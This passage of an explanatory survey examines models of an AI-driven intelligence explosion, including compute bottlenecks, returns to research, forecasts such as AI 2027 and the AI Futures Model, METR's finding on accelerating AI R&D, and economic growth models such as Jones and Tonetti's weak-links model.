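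Whitfill and Wu work out when progress becomes infinite in finite time with a fixed stock of chips and fully automated research. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. Human researchers could then produce the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

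Ho and Whitfill apply the middle case to their own estimates of r. If labour's share is one-third, each estimate falls to a third of its value, so even the 1.9 for language models drops to about 0.6. The figures behind Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up in 17 months therefore imply an accelerating loop only if AI labour can replace compute fairly easily.

### What four companies' spending shows

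Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company responds to falling compute prices by raising its compute per employee by a larger percentage than the change in relative prices, the two inputs are good substitutes. In their equation, σ is the slope of

log(research compute / staff) against log(wage / price of compute).

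They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their first version of the calculation estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour very good substitutes. Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so the input is the number of such experiments the company can run. This version estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

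The results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell while the size of the largest models grew even faster. If compute becomes half as expensive but a leading model needs four times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs twice as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute throughout this period. If the useful input is raw compute, this suggests that it can replace other inputs, since companies bought much more of it as its price fell. But if the useful input is full-scale experiments, companies kept paying for them as they became more expensive, which suggests that they have no substitute.

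The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later found that final training runs took under 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption weakens the second version most, because it makes the number of full-scale experiments the same every year. The staff figures also include people who do no research.

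Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways and describe the results as similar. The second version gives an elasticity near or below zero in almost every check, but the first is less stable. Its σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just under the threshold of 1, when they calculate the price of compute differently.

Companies still benefit from buying more chips even though compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude, which is evidence against a very low σ for raw compute. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, labour should long ago have become so scarce relative to compute that extra chips were almost useless. This argument is weaker if researchers need full-scale experiments, because the largest models grew along with the supply of compute.

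### Whether small experiments are enough

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could test more and more ideas. This does not help in Whitfill and Wu's second version. If algorithmic efficiency (A) doubles, a company can train a model as good as its current one with half the compute. But it will instead use all its chips to train a better model, and an experiment at that new scale takes as much compute as the old one did. Better algorithms relieve the shortage only if researchers can keep learning from models well behind the most advanced ones.

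Researchers already use small experiments to predict the results of large ones to some extent. Chan and colleagues point to scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's performance from the results of small models. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-scale one, a company can run a thousand times as many. However, Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To escape the compute bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small experiments.

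Scaling laws can also be wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for how much data to use as models grow. Chan and colleagues cite it as an example of successful prediction, but according to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers found that the rule was wrong, partly because the experiments behind it used models that were too small. Researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022, and the correction produced the 3.7-fold gain in efficiency.

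Gundlach and colleagues think that some valuable algorithms may even look worse than existing ones at small scale, so a company short of compute would discard them. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports a University of Chicago team's finding that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm. Both studies cover what human researchers found while compute was growing, so they do not show how well a much larger workforce would do with small experiments. But they make it unwise to assume that small experiments will be enough.

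The question remained open in autumn 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour. It does not model the possibility that a shortage of experimental compute stops the process, and leaves that for later research.

### Proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of the existing data would add little. They suggest giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. They would also test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much past progress came from better data. If most of it came from better data, they would consider a software-driven explosion less likely, although AI systems might also learn to produce better data themselves. Few organisations could run these tests at the scale of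 leading models, because doing so would require a leading company's compute.

Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labour as well as compute, and suggest using AI agents instead of extra staff to reduce the cost. Their cheapest proposal is a survey in which research managers would say how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

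Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to give a clear answer. In the constant-elasticity formula, it multiplies research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2, and no manager could estimate research effort precisely enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times as much labour, the multiples are about 2 and 30. No company could hire enough people for such a test, but one with capable research agents could give some teams a hundred times as many agents as others, with the same compute for experiments.

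## Models of the whole loop: whether it speeds up, how fast and how far

The simplest idea production function describes only the stage in which AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed and the returns to research effort never change. Models of the whole loop also cover what comes before and after. In them, AI takes over research tasks gradually, research uses chips as well as researchers, and software can improve only up to a limit. Researchers can use these additions to estimate how fast and how far progress would go, but each addition depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

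### Gradual automation

Automating most of research is very different from automating all of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for the most research a company could do if AI handled a share α of the tasks with unlimited compute and people did the rest:

research capacity = human researchers / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which must be below 1. If σ is 0, automating nine-tenths of the tasks multiplies capacity by ten, because all the people can move to the remaining tenth. This is the limit Thorstad described. If σ is 0.5, automating half the tasks multiplies capacity by at most 4, automating nine-tenths multiplies it by at most 100, and automating 99 per cent multiplies it by at most 10,000.

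Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. A company could automate task after task with modest results, then speed up sharply as people stopped being the bottleneck. Forecasts of the speed depend heavily on how long the last few tasks still need people, and on whether the company has enough chips to use the extra capacity.

### Davidson's 2023 model and AI 2027

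Tom Davidson built an early model of the whole loop in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Davidson started with an estimate, based on the human brain, of the compute needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by A) must increase for AI to go from doing a fifth of them to doing all of them. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI does more of the tasks and research effort rises. This produces better software, which raises effective compute again.

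With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. With newer data, it predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, most of the error came from the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Davidson, and Cotra in an earlier forecast, came close on spending and the price of compute, but expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year when the true figure was about 200 per cent. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 32 months at the lower rate and in under eight months at the higher one.

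The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over its coding and then its research, leading to an intelligence explosion in 2027. *Introducing AI 2027* describes this as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, had already moved his median date for the explosion to 2028, and others on the team had later dates. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put real progress at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario was right about the automation of coding in early 2026, but wrongly predicted that China would bring its AI projects together by the middle of the year.

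### The initial jump, the returns and the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model what happens once AI can do AI research. Their results depend on four main quantities:

- how much faster software improves when a company first deploys such AI
- the returns to research effort, r
- how far today's software is from the best possible
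- how quickly the benefit of adding more researchers in parallel diminishes.

A simplified calculation shows how the first three interact. It assumes that A doubles every six months before full automation, that β is 1, and that software can improve by 24 more doublings, or 12 years of progress at the old pace. The table gives the progress in the first year after full automation, measured in years at the old pace.

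| Initial speed-up | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 times | 2.8 | 4 | 12 (ceiling reached after 11 months) |
| 10 times | 5 | 10 | 12 (ceiling reached after 4.5 months) |

Without an initial jump, r makes little difference in the first year. With a tenfold jump, five years of progress fit into one year even though r is below 1 and the pace is falling. When r is above 1, the ceiling determines total progress, while r and the initial jump determine how soon progress ends.

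The AI Futures Project points out that Davidson and Houlden estimate the strength of the loop mainly from efficiency trends, and that their model leaves out growth in a company's compute supply. It tries to improve on both in its own model.

### Research taste as the driving force

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the forecasts behind AI 2027, has three stages. AI first learns to do all of a company's coding. It then matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Finally, it improves itself without people until it approaches the limits of intelligence. In all three stages, the rate of progress depends on compute, human labour and AI's abilities.

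In this model, better coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments, while better taste keeps helping because it gets more out of each experiment. The fastest explosions in the model come from what the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity", which requires AI's taste to improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. For example, a doubling of effective compute might make the next improvement take 1.5 times as much research effort. With the same number of experiments, progress would then accelerate if the doubling also made each experiment twice as productive, but slow if it made each one only 1.2 times as productive.

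This might get around the compute bottleneck, but it relies on the ability that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking in research agents. However, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste. Those tests used tasks with checkable answers, on which AI systems usually do best.

In December 2025, with the forecaster Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of fully automated coding, and a 43 per cent chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip-making and the wider economy. In some runs, the intelligence explosion stalled until more compute became available.

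By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to predict the date of automated coding from how much AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of this method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times, the doubling time at five months, and the speed-up at full automation at 20 times. The speed-up minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would take 15 months. The forecast therefore relies on people's estimates of their own productivity, which METR's trial showed can be badly wrong.

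### The strength of each link

Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether the loop is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. They draw AI research as a graph with arrows from each input to what it helps produce, such as from algorithmic efficiency (A) to AI capabilities (C). The strength of each arrow is an elasticity.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one low elasticity can make the whole loop weak. If 1 per cent more A raises C by 2 per cent, and 1 per cent more C makes algorithms improve 0.3 per cent faster, then 1 per cent more A makes algorithms improve 0.6 per cent faster, and the loop's strength is 0.6.

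The basic version of the model has two loops. In one, past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder, with a strength of 1 − β in the earlier notation. In the other, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the strengths of the two loops sum to more than 1, so the strength of the core loop must exceed β. This is equivalent to the earlier condition that r × a × b exceed 1.

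To calibrate the condition, Cunningham and colleagues assume that r is 1. The condition then requires a tenfold rise in A to raise research effort at least tenfold. Such a rise in A adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent in logarithmic terms, or nearly 17 per cent in ordinary terms. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research that much more productive.

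They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which they spread over those 16 points. This gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, below the required 1.

That number could easily be wrong in either direction:

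- The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it describes people's own work. If experimental compute matters as much as labour, four times the labour gives only twice the research effort, and the loop's strength falls to 0.28.
- The estimates of A's growth in the previous section give values of r from 0.4 to 2.1. With a fourfold gain in research effort, they put the strength of the loop anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2.

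In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The effect of each additional point also seems to be growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-1 and GPT-2 were too weak to help with research.

A fuller version of the model adds loops through revenue, in which more capable AI earns a company more money to buy chips and data that make its AI more capable still. If the software loop had a strength of 0.56 and the revenue loops added 0.5, the total would exceed 1 although neither part did. The acceleration would then depend on buying chips, which take time to make and install, so it would develop more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this version, partly because most of the companies' spending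 depends on investors' expectations rather than current revenue.

### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

The core loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms, so the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy can lag behind. Suppose A doubles in 12 months, then in nine, then in seven, and these doublings raise broad capabilities by 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. Algorithmic progress is then accelerating while broad progress is slowing down. Broad progress can accelerate too only if the broad improvement from each further gain in A does not shrink too quickly.

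Ord similarly argues that even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kinds of system good at tasks that no program can score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Mathematics and software could then advance rapidly while messier fields moved slowly. But a system good only at improving algorithms might discover how to make AI learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

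Even a narrow acceleration may be temporary. In the earlier example of two algorithms that each use half of the compute, a 1 per cent improvement in one at first raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After AI has made that algorithm ten times as efficient, another 1 per cent improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.09 per cent. The loop's strength could therefore start above 1 and fall far below 1 by the end.

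### After METR's finding

Cunningham and colleagues published their calibration in September 2026. In November METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. The two results are compatible, because a loop too weak to sustain itself still amplifies progress from other sources. If the loop's strength is 0.5, every 1 per cent of progress that comes from new chips and staff leads to another 0.5 per cent through the loop, then 0.25 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. In general, the pace settles at

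1 / (1 − strength of the loop)

times what it would be without the loop. A strength of 0.56 would make progress 2.3 times as fast. METR's figures imply that AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to a strength of 0.41. At 0.9, progress would be ten times as fast for as long as chips and staff kept growing at their usual rates, so an intelligence explosion in the sense of years compressed into months does not require a self-sustaining loop.

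Cotra's "naive extrapolation" from METR's finding leads to superintelligence within about a year if the acceleration compounds. This requires the loop to keep getting stronger, since a loop with a constant strength of 0.41 would leave the pace at 1.7 times the old one. The loop could strengthen because most of the gains from automation come when automation is nearly complete, but it might not if experimental compute becomes scarcer or the tasks left to people are the hardest to automate.

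The finding surprised most forecasters. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Less than three months before the report, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

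Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues revised their forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all office work will arrive before 2028.

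They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste gives July or September 2027 for AI that can replace the researchers. Extending Anthropic's data on how many of its tasks are automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Among runs of the AI Futures Model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

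The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it seems, because they all rely heavily on data from one company over about a year. The February date is the least convincing, because a model that assigned a very low probability to the observed speed-up is probably wrong somewhere, and selecting its most extreme runs doesn't correct the mistake. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. All but one of the dates fall within a range of about a year, but they are estimates of when AI will take over research and give little indication of how much progress would accelerate afterwards.

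### Generation time

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous. Ord argues that self-improvement happens in steps, because a new system has to exist before it can help build the next one, and that this changes which kinds of growth are possible.

The generation time can differ from one trip round the loop to the next. Ord proves that A becomes infinite in finite time only if two conditions hold:

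1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
2. The improvements, added together, have no upper limit.

Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, A stays finite at every date, even if each trip multiplies it by 2^A. But A reaches infinity if the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, even if that trip adds only 1/n to A. Infinite growth therefore depends far more on how quickly the trips shorten than on how much each one achieves.

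Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, but it would still allow an explosion. For example, if each trip around the loop took three months and added A² to A, then A would grow from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million within one year. In a continuous model, the same rule would make A infinite in a finite time.

Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through four phases. At first it is exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation times get close to their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as it nears a ceiling. Only the second phase looks like an approach to infinity. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

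### Research that has to wait its turn

In the usual equation, a company can speed up research without limit by adding researchers. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions this. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output, because it can do the same thing twice. But if two research teams do the same thing, they make the same discovery, and the second copy is almost worthless. Doubling progress requires dividing the work, coordinating it and combining the results. Trammell argues that earlier models have left out how well researchers can do this.

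*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with the related point that extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do except wait for experiments that must happen one after another. If a discovery takes ten week-long experiments, each designed from the results of the last, no number of researchers can make it in less than ten weeks.

The limit on parallel work can change. Researchers with better judgment might need four experiments instead of ten, and they might learn part of the answer from old data. Faster chips could shorten each experiment. An explosion would then depend partly on how quickly better AI raises the limit, which nobody has measured. The limit matters more for forecasts that rely on running millions of copies of an AI system than for those that rely on each copy becoming a better researcher.

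### Training runs, data and physical limits

Training is the clearest example of a step that takes time. If each new model takes three months to train, a company can complete at most four generations a year. To fit ten years of progress into one year, each generation would have to contribute two and a half years of progress. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that leading training runs will stop getting longer by around 2027, and earlier work showing that developers can significantly improve a model without expensive retraining.

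The AI Futures Project left training time out of its model until August 2026. Adding it made the predicted explosions somewhat slower and reduced the chance of very fast ones. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suspects the model omits other slow steps too, and gave a 25 per cent chance that such unknown delays would make even the fastest explosions take at least six months.

Data might be a tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Some of those gains, such as filtering out poor text before training, can probably happen only once. Others come from building tasks for reinforcement learning. AI systems could learn to build those tasks themselves, which would make better data part of the loop. But if the data must come from people or slow experiments, adding more AI researchers won't produce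 it much faster. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland guesses that a more realistic treatment would make the forecast dates a little later.

Physical limits on an intelligence explosion are probably the most distant. Ord lists several limits that an explosion could reach earlier, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, the available training data and flaws in the AI system that starts the process. These limits could be at very different levels of capability, so two explosions with the same early course could end with very different systems. An explosion could also stop before it produces anything close to a perfect reasoner.

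### Conclusions that hold across the models

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, which offers a check on how much the forecasts depend on the details. If compute and algorithms kept improving at the rates of early 2026, the simpler model's median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI R&D was late 2032. In most runs, research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. These results don't require the complete automation of coding or the superhuman research taste that drive the AI Futures Project's fastest forecasts. In this model, extremely powerful AI by the mid-2030s depends on continued growth in compute but not on a software-driven intelligence explosion.

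A large speed-up from full automation is similarly robust, occurring whether r is above or below 1, as long as compute doesn't limit the initial jump too severely. Davidson thinks the evidence on self-sustaining acceleration "could still go either way", but expects automation to make AI progress much faster in both cases. But no model with a ceiling or a minimum generation time produces infinite growth.

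Whether the loop can keep speeding itself up on a fixed stock of chips depends on assumptions that the data can't yet settle. Modest changes in r, in the importance of experimental compute or in the growth of research taste can reverse the answer. Forecast dates are even less stable. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for automated coding three to five years later, more because it had improved its model than because of new evidence. Eleven months later it moved its forecasts earlier, and the biggest reason was METR's report on one company.

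## Growth models of the whole economy, and where the two fields' assumptions differ

Growth models cover everything an economy produces, including food, housing and medical care, whereas models of AI research cover a few companies, their staff and their chips. The economists who use growth models mostly forecast far less change. They usually start from the long-run record of growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for some 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet.

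### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus asked in 2015 whether that record was about to end, in work later published as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021). He named computer scientists as the main proponents of a "singularity", by which he meant a point after which information technology and AI make economic growth rise sharply. He thought the answer depended mainly on how well information technology can substitute for other inputs.

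Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation from the paper. The number of workers is constant, capital (machines, buildings and software) becomes 10 per cent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation is constant, because a growing share of income goes to the input that is improving.

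The process is slow. If a third of all income goes to machines and their number stays the same, an elasticity of 1.25 means that the ratio of machе income to workers' income rises by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, the machines' share takes roughly 35 years to reach half, and their contribution to growth rises from about 3.3 to 5 percentage points over that time.

An economy on this path would show signs of it long before growth exploded, and Nordhaus derived six that he could check. Two of them were that productivity growth should be speeding up and that capital's share of income should be rising towards 100 per cent. Productivity growth was in fact slowing down. Overall, two of the six signs pointed towards a singularity and four pointed away from it. According to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

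Newer data on capital's share look similar. In American private business, the share rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. At that pace, it would take about another 150 years to reach 100 per cent.

These tests are good evidence that a singularity was not already under way, but much weaker evidence about what happens once AI systems can do most office work, because the data come from years when AI could not do that work. The test of capital's share also assumes that machines and workers are good substitutes. In some later models they are not, and growth accelerates without limit while capital's share stays near 37 per cent, so Nordhaus's test would not detect the explosion.

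### Why the tasks left to people dominate costs

Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. In their model, an economy consists of many tasks, each done by either people or machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the economy needs some of every task.

In a simple model economy, machines do the farming and people do the nursing. The two tasks are equally important, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If the machines become ten times as productive, total output rises by only about 80 per cent. Food becomes so cheap that farming's share of spending falls from 50 to 9 per cent, leaving 91 per cent for nursing. A second tenfold improvement in farming raises total output by only another 9 per cent.

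Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. The sectors that improve fastest shrink as a share of the economy, and growth comes to depend on those that are essential but hard to improve. Computing has followed this pattern. Computers are in almost every workplace, but because their prices have fallen so quickly, information technology still accounts for less than 5 per cent of American output.

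Automating more tasks has the opposite effect, because it shifts spending back to machines and lets people concentrate on the tasks that remain. National statistics can therefore look ordinary even when automation is nearly complete. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year and eventually do almost everything, yet growth settles at about 2 per cent a year and machines' share of income levels off at around a third. Workers earn the other two-thirds or so from a tiny and shrinking set of essential tasks.

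### When output could still explode

Growth can explode in the same model if no tasks are left to people. Once machines produce all goods, including more machines, the growth rate of output is

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation + growth of technology.

Suppose a fifth of output goes into new capital, each $3 of capital at first produces $1 of output a year, 5 per cent of capital wears out annually and technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Output initially grows by about 3.7 per cent a year. After 35 years, technology has doubled the output of each unit of capital, and growth has risen to about 10 per cent. The growth rate keeps rising but stays finite at every date, which makes this a Type I explosion.

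Automating all research is more powerful. If research is done by machines paid for from current output, output becomes infinite in finite time as long as past discoveries help researchers make larger absolute gains (β below 1 in the idea production function). Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the whole American economy, so this simple version of the model would not explode if machines had the same returns to research as humans have had.

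Partial automation can be enough if the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, because then no single task puts a hard limit on output. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and β is 0.5. Output then becomes infinite in finite time if 1 per cent more ideas raises output by more than 0.5 per cent.

In their last example, which is closest to Good's argument, an AI improves itself until its ability at cognitive tasks becomes infinite, but physical tasks remain essential. Output stays finite unless the AI can also improve physical tasks without limit. Aghion and colleagues doubt that it always could. Computers became more than a hundred billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, but power plants improved only modestly, because the laws of thermodynamics limit how much work an engine can get from heat. In this example, computer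 scientists could be right about an intelligence explosion even if economic growth hardly changed.

Incentives could also hold growth back. Suppose each innovation takes two steps, one that machines can do and then one that requires people. If AI makes the first step almost instantaneous, a newer product replaces each product almost at once. Nobody can then profit from the human step, so people stop doing it and growth fades. This would apply less to a company that automated both steps.

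### The weak-links model

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call the essential tasks "weak links". A standard example of a weak link is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, and a business uses whichever is cheaper. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of only 0.3. Both machines and people improve as ideas accumulate, but machines improve much faster, so they gradually take over more tasks. The resulting growth pays for more research, which leads to more automation, a cycle Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel.

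To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened, because the tasks still done by people, the weak links, would have limited the gains from improving the same machines.

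Jones and Tonetti describe the measurement as "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation is half of ChatGPT's figure, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The model gives a simple formula for what happens if some tasks become infinitely productive. If those tasks account for a share s of spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

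(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. Infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by about 1 per cent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI does all the work a person could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. Infinite productivity at that work would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its original level if σ is 0.75.

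These figures hold everything else constant, including the pace of research. A very productive AI workforce would also make discoveries that improved the remaining tasks. The static formula leaves out this effect, which the full model includes.

### Two projections

Jones and Tonetti run the full model with two sets of assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than with constant growth. The results are almost the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3 per cent of them.

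If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones's slides from May 2026 use a newer version of the model, in which growth in this scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

The gap between the two projections comes from the strength of the flywheel. For the case in which machines approach full automation but never quite reach it, Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula:

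strength = (growth in people's productivity + 1.43 × automation rate) / growth of total output.

The automation rate is the percentage by which the share of tasks left to people shrinks each year, and 1.43 is 1/(1 − 0.3). If the strength is above 1, output becomes infinite in finite time. In private business, people's productivity grows by 0.5 per cent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 per cent and total output grows by 3 per cent. These figures give a strength of just under 1. In the computer industry, the automation rate is 4 per cent and the strength is about 2.

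Private business is therefore extremely close to the dividing line. By this formula, an automation rate of about 1.75 per cent would put it on the other side, and nobody can measure automation that precisely. The model is better at predicting the next few decades than the final outcome. Crossing the line would barely change the forecast for 2060, because growth accelerates very slowly when the strength is close to 1 on either side.

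A slow explosion also depends on the assumption that AI will not automate tasks much faster than computers have. Jones and Tonetti regard their two projections as extremes and think the future will probably fall between them. Many AI researchers would consider the faster projection too slow.

### Objections to weak links

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that little in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He takes his figures from an earlier version of the paper he criticises, but his arguments apply to the later version too.

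His most important objection is that the weak-links model can't represent recursive self-improvement. Better AI algorithms and better plumbing both add to the model's single stock of ideas. It uses the returns to research for the whole economy, with r at about a third. Most estimates for AI software are higher, and some are well above 1. A self-improvement loop could accelerate inside AI companies for years before it was large enough to affect the economy-wide average. Because the model doesn't include such a loop, its projections are not evidence against one.

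Coey also expects inventors to concentrate on the bottlenecks, because relieving those is most profitable, whereas the model assumes that each new idea improves every task. But inventors have always had this incentive, and the historical automation rate already includes its effect. To change the forecast much, AI would have to make it easier to aim research at particular tasks. Coey mentions this possibility, and suggests that AI could change the exponents of the idea production function by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

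Another suggestion is to add "digital workers" as a third input alongside machines and people. A company could increase their number by investing in AI, which would relieve the shortage of human labour. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, a digital worker is a machine that can take over many tasks at almost the same time. This objection is about how quickly the share of tasks left to people will shrink, and it has little force for tasks that require a body.

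Finally, Coey points out that people often use AI to do a task better without handing it over. In the model, human workers improve by 0.5 per cent a year. If AI raised that rate to 2 per cent on the tasks people still do, growth would immediately rise by 1.5 percentage points, a large change by historical standards but far from explosive.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but disputes its timing. The blog's author expects robots to match a typical human worker by around 2030 and the economy to be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. A newer version of the model lowers the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 0.2, but the author argues that this matters only while people are the weak links, and that things like energy supply would limit growth after that.

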